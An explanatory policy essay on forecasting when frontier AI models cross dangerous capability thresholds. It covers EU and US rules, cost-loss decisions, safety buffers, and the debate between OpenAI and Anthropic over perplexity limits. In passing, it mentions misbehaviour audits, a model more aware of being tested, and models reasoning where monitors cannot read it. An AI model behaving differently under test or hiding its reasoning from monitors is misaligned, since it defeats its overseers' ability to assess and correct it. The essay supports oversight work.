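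The width of the range should come from how far benchmark scores and real-world performance have differed before. For AI research, a forecaster who takes Naam's comparison seriously might allow for anything from no gap to a factor of 33, which is zero to five doublings. If that is an 80% interval, the line moves up by 2.5 doublings and has a standard deviation of about two doublings. The illustrative forecast used a line at 160 hours for a month of real research work, and the chance that METR's measure reaches that line within 12 months is 70%. After shifting the line and adding its variance to the crossing formula, the chance that models can do a month of real research work by then is 24%.

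For hacking, the Astra case gives a minimum width for the uncertainty about where the Critical line falls. A forecaster who had put the line at 60% on ExploitGym would have been wrong by at least 0.7 in log-odds. With a standard deviation of 0.7, the forecaster's 80% range for the line would have run from 38% to 79%, and a dangerous model at 42.4% would not have been a great surprise. One case is not enough to set the width for future thresholds, but it is a good reason to distrust a narrower range.

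In biology, widening the range on a written test may not be enough. The missing ability could be skill at the laboratory bench, which no written test score would establish. If a forecaster sees a 40% chance of this, even a perfect score can't justify a probability of danger above 60% based on the written test alone. Repeating the laboratory trial with current models would reduce that uncertainty more than another written benchmark would.

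## What should developers and regulators do with the probability?

A developer can use the probability that a model will cross a dangerous capability threshold to decide when to start building safeguards, how soon to test again and how far below the threshold to set a warning level. European rules already call for such forecasts from some developers but don't specify how to use them.

### Duties to forecast

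The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets the clearest duty. Its text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires developers to define measurable "risk tiers" based on what a model can do, including at least one tier higher than the model has reached. These tiers are capability thresholds. For each risk with tiers, developers must estimate when they "reasonably foresee" having a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must state their assumptions and uncertainties.

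The Code is voluntary. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories. Meta declined to sign, so it has to show in some other way that it complies with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission was due to begin enforcement in August 2026.

The duty has a large gap because it attaches no probability to "reasonably foresee." In the illustrative forecast of a 160-hour time horizon, the chance of a crossing reaches 10% after about four and a half months, 50% after nine and 90% after 17. A developer could defend any of these dates as its estimate. A regulator would learn much more by asking for all three dates.

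American state laws concentrate on published safety frameworks. California's SB 53 makes a large developer's framework legally binding, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. These developers must also send the state summaries, by default every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Kodama and Chen list no duty to forecast. A developer that promises forecasts in its framework must produce them, which gives developers a reason not to promise any. New York's similar RAISE Act and an Illinois law both take effect on 1 January 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the Illinois law is the first to require independent safety audits of frontier models.

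Developers' policies used to contain more numbers. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, promised tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) and at least every three months. It also set a safety buffer of a sixfold increase, deliberately larger than the fourfold interval between tests. In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the three-month interval to six months to avoid rushed testing. Google's first framework, from May 2024, aimed for a test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. The alert thresholds in Google's current framework serve the same purpose as Anthropic's buffer. Developers who want to include a forecast in their policies can use a template by METR (2025), which is based mainly on the EU Code and has a section called "Estimated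 timelines to higher tiers".

### When to start building safeguards

Weather forecasters have a simple rule for acting on a probability, the cost-loss rule. Suppose that preparing costs C, and that it would prevent a loss of L if the event happens. Someone who prepares pays C either way. Someone who doesn't will lose pL on average, where p is the probability of the event. Preparing is therefore cheaper on average when

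p > C / L.

If safeguards cost $20 million and would prevent $200 million of damage, the developer should build them when the probability of crossing the threshold exceeds 10%. At 21%, doing nothing costs $42 million on average, while at 4% it costs $8 million. If the safeguards would prevent only $100 million of that damage, the cutoff rises to 20%.

This version treats preparation as a single yes-or-no choice, but a developer can also start later. Suppose the safeguards take B months to build. Waiting another month saves c, the cost of having them a month early. But it also means that they will be ready a month later, and if a model has crossed by then, the developer will spend an extra month with a dangerous model and no safeguards. If that month costs ℓ, the developer should start as soon as

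P(crossing within B months) > c / ℓ.

Developers should therefore use the probability for the date when safeguards started today would be ready. Suppose c is $2 million and ℓ is $20 million, so the cutoff is again 10%. In the illustrative forecast, the probability is 4% at three months and 21% at six. Developers should start building safeguards that take six months today, even though a crossing this quarter is unlikely. They can wait about six weeks to start safeguards that take three months, unless new evidence arrives.

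The rule should use the probability that a model will have the dangerous ability, rather than the probability that it will reach a benchmark score. Allowing for the gap between time horizons and practical research work lowered the 12-month probability from 70% to 24%. With a cutoff of 10%, the developer should start a year-long project at either probability. With a cutoff of 40%, the developer should start it at 70% but not at 24%.

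Developers also don't bear all of the loss. If three quarters of the $20 million falls on other people, the company's own loss is $5 million a month, and its cutoff rises from 10% to 40%. On the same forecast, it would start nearly four months later than is best for society. This is a good reason for regulators to set the cutoff, or at least to make companies state theirs.

### Test intervals and safety buffers

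The same forecast can set the date of the next test. In the illustrative forecast, if a developer accepts a 5% chance that the frontier crosses the threshold before the next test, that test is due in 3.4 months. The Code lets developers choose what triggers their lighter tests, such as time passed or training compute used. It requires them to review the whole framework, including the forecast, at least once a year. A year is a long gap between reviews when the forecast probability of a crossing within that year is 70%.

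A safety buffer is the distance between the dangerous level and a lower alert line at which the developer starts to act. It has to cover the progress that models make before the safeguards are ready, plus an allowance for error. With the drift μ and variance V(h) from the crossing formula, a 5% risk requires a buffer of

μh + 1.645 × √V(h).

Here h is the longest possible wait between a test result that falls just short of the alert line and working safeguards. It equals the time until the next test plus the time needed to build the safeguards. The table applies this to the 160-hour line.

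| Longest wait | Expected progress | Allowance for error | Alert line |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 doublings | 1.3 doublings | 64 hours |
| 1 month | 0.3 | 1.4 | 50 hours |
| 3 months | 0.8 | 1.6 | 30 hours |
| 6 months | 1.7 | 1.9 | 14 hours |
| 9 months | 2.5 | 2.1 | 6.5 hours |

A developer that tests every three months can set the alert at 30 hours, just above today's 27 hours, if its safeguards are ready. If it would then need six months to build them, it has to set the alert at 6.5 hours. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 was already well above that.

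Testing more often helps only up to a point, because the level error remains. Even with no wait, the alert line has to be at 64 hours. For a developer with a three-month wait, halving the level error would raise the alert line from 30 hours to 42, and cutting the wait to one month would raise it to 50.

Anthropic's 2023 buffer looks small by comparison. It was sixfold, with tests at every fourfold increase, which left room for two doublings of expected progress and a further factor of 1.5, or 0.6 doublings, for error. In the three-month row above, the allowance for error is almost twice the expected progress. The units differ, so the comparison is rough, but a buffer that covers little more than the test interval is enough only if the tests are nearly exact.

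The Code also requires a safety margin but doesn't specify its size. The margin must account for later improvements in capability, tests that understate a model's ability, the accuracy of similar assessments in the past, and safeguards that attackers get around. The formula covers the improvements and the measurement error if the forecaster has corrected for known biases, but weak safeguards need a separate allowance.

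### OpenAI's proposal for a limit on perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed measuring the frontier without benchmark tasks. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token. Its log-perplexity, also called its pretraining loss, is the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a 50% chance would have a log-perplexity of 0.69.

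Pachocki proposed "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would promise not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI well enough. In the same passage, quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7, without knowing what they will be.

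Pachocki also published the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models on a sample of the company's own code, which makes it possible to forecast a crossing. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. OpenAI's unreleased November model was at 0.732. At the recent pace, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in four. At the old pace, it would take 17 and 28 months. The recent pace has lasted only nine months, so forecasts should also give some weight to the old one.

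Loss is useful for forecasting because it doesn't saturate as easily as a benchmark, and developers can measure it before the later stages of training, which adds to the warning time. But it is hard to know which capabilities a given loss implies. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on the scale. In the crossing formula, a forecast in loss may have a small level error, but the position of the line is very uncertain.

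Comparisons between companies are also hard. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word, so each token is easier to predict and Anthropic's models seem closer to any fixed limit on loss per token. Measuring loss per character of the same text would remove this problem, but the companies would have to agree on the text.

### Anthropic's reply

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The most important for forecasting is that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. The figures below are from a Chinese report on the post, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). AECI is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The two companies'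 losses are not comparable.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but let through o3, which scored 12 points higher on the index. From GPT-4o to o3, the loss hardly changed while the index rose by 22 points, more than a year and a half of progress at 14 points a year. A forecaster who tracked only the loss would have seen almost no progress towards crossing the threshold.

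Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* uses 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 to estimate how much progress would continue under a limit. Among models with equal perplexity, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% (95% interval 35% to 75%) of the 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall.

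If the same ratio held for time horizons at the frontier, a limit that took effect today would lower the 12-month probability in the illustrative forecast from 70% to 28%. The ends of Ivanov's interval give 17% and 48%. The real reduction would probably be smaller, because companies that could no longer improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else. Ivanov is also unsure whether the finding carries over to closed models.

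Another drawback Kaplan raises is that developers could make their loss look worse and lose almost nothing by it. For example, they could change the final part of pretraining without weakening the finished model, and customers don't pay for a low loss. Ivanov gives the extreme case of a model that never outputs the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity but could be arbitrarily capable. So once a limit was in force, a slower fall in loss would be poor evidence of slower progress. Developers would have more to lose by lowering their score on a capability index, because they would have to sell a worse product or lie about the result.

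Finally, Kaplan argues that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning on smaller models, which may be less safe. Among four recent Claude models that went through later training together, misbehaviour scores in an automated audit fell from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest. This is weak evidence, as Kaplan partly concedes, because the largest model was also the most aware of being tested. Kaplan also accepts that stronger pretraining may let models do more reasoning where monitors can't read it.

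Anthropic would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability index measured after training, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research. The index is closer than loss to what thresholds describe, so it is less uncertain which score corresponds to a threshold. But the score is available later, and companies can train for the benchmarks behind it. A forecaster can use both loss and the index. In Ivanov's data, perplexity and release date together explained 90% of the variation in index scores, so a developer could predict a model's score from its loss months before finishing the model.

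Developers would help outsiders immediately by publishing either measure for their internal models. Anthropic's best internal model in November scored 186.3 on AECI, 6.9 points above Fable 5.2, its best public model. At a rate of 14 points a year, a forecast that starts from the public model is about six months behind.

Both measures are better guides than training compute, which current laws rely on. SB 53 covers developers who have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10²⁶ computing operations. 机器之心 reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer operations than that.

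### Is a published probability falsely precise?

A figure such as 21% can look more exact than the guesses behind it. With a doubling time of seven months instead of 3.6, the same six-month forecast gives 6%. Critics can fairly say that a developer who publishes only "21%" hides how much the forecast depends on the assumed doubling time.

The remedy is to publish both figures next to the cutoff for action. For safeguards that take six months to build, the probability ranges from 6% to 21%, depending on the pace of progress. A 10% cutoff falls within that range, so better evidence about the pace could change the decision and is worth gathering. For safeguards that take a year to build, the range is 28% to 70%. Both figures are above the cutoff, so the developer should start in either case, and a more precise estimate would not change that decision.

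A company that decides not to start taking precautions is acting as if the probability were below its cutoff, even if it never states a number. Outsiders can't check that judgement if nobody wrote it down.

The cost-loss rule uses only the average probability, so a developer can apply it even though back-tests can't yet distinguish a 7% risk from a 25% one, which fall on either side of a 10% cutoff. If a forecaster thinks the true chance is equally likely to be 5% or 25%, the average is 15%, which is above the cutoff, and the developer should start. For the same reason, being unsure about a small probability doesn't justify treating it as zero.

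### Should developers forecast their own crossings?

A developer who publishes a low probability can postpone expensive safeguards and attract less scrutiny. Scoring the forecasts does too little to deter developers from understating the risk. If the honest figure is 21% and the company announces 5%, its expected Brier score worsens by only 0.026, and crossings are so rare that nobody could detect the bias from a few results. Bova and colleagues warn that competition can stop developers from acting even on good estimates of danger.

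Companies can also have an incentive to overstate the probability. Anthropic told investors that it might soon meet its AI research threshold, and a company raising money may gain by appearing close to a breakthrough. A regulator therefore can't add the same correction to every company's number.

Kodama and Chen note that the EU Code already requires developers to keep their risk staff independent and give them incentives to estimate risk correctly. The Code also lets developers draw on forecasts made jointly with other companies, which would make an unusually low estimate stand out. A company whose forecasts regularly start too low will also have to keep raising them, which violates the martingale property. A regulator can look for that pattern before any threshold is crossed.

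Outside forecasters need access to be of much use. In its assessment of Anthropic, METR was able to say whether redactions had affected its findings, but not to disclose the redacted evidence. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes Anthropic's plan to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk staff. Regulators need forecasters too. When the Commission published the Code, the chairs who led the drafting of its safety chapter warned that nobody at the EU's AI Office had the job of following the frontier of AI, and called for a foresight unit.

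Such a unit could use a published formula to calculate a default probability for each threshold from public scores. Developers would have to use the default or a higher number unless they showed the regulator evidence for a lower one. A developer with worrying internal results could still withhold them and use the default, so the regulator would also need the internal scores.
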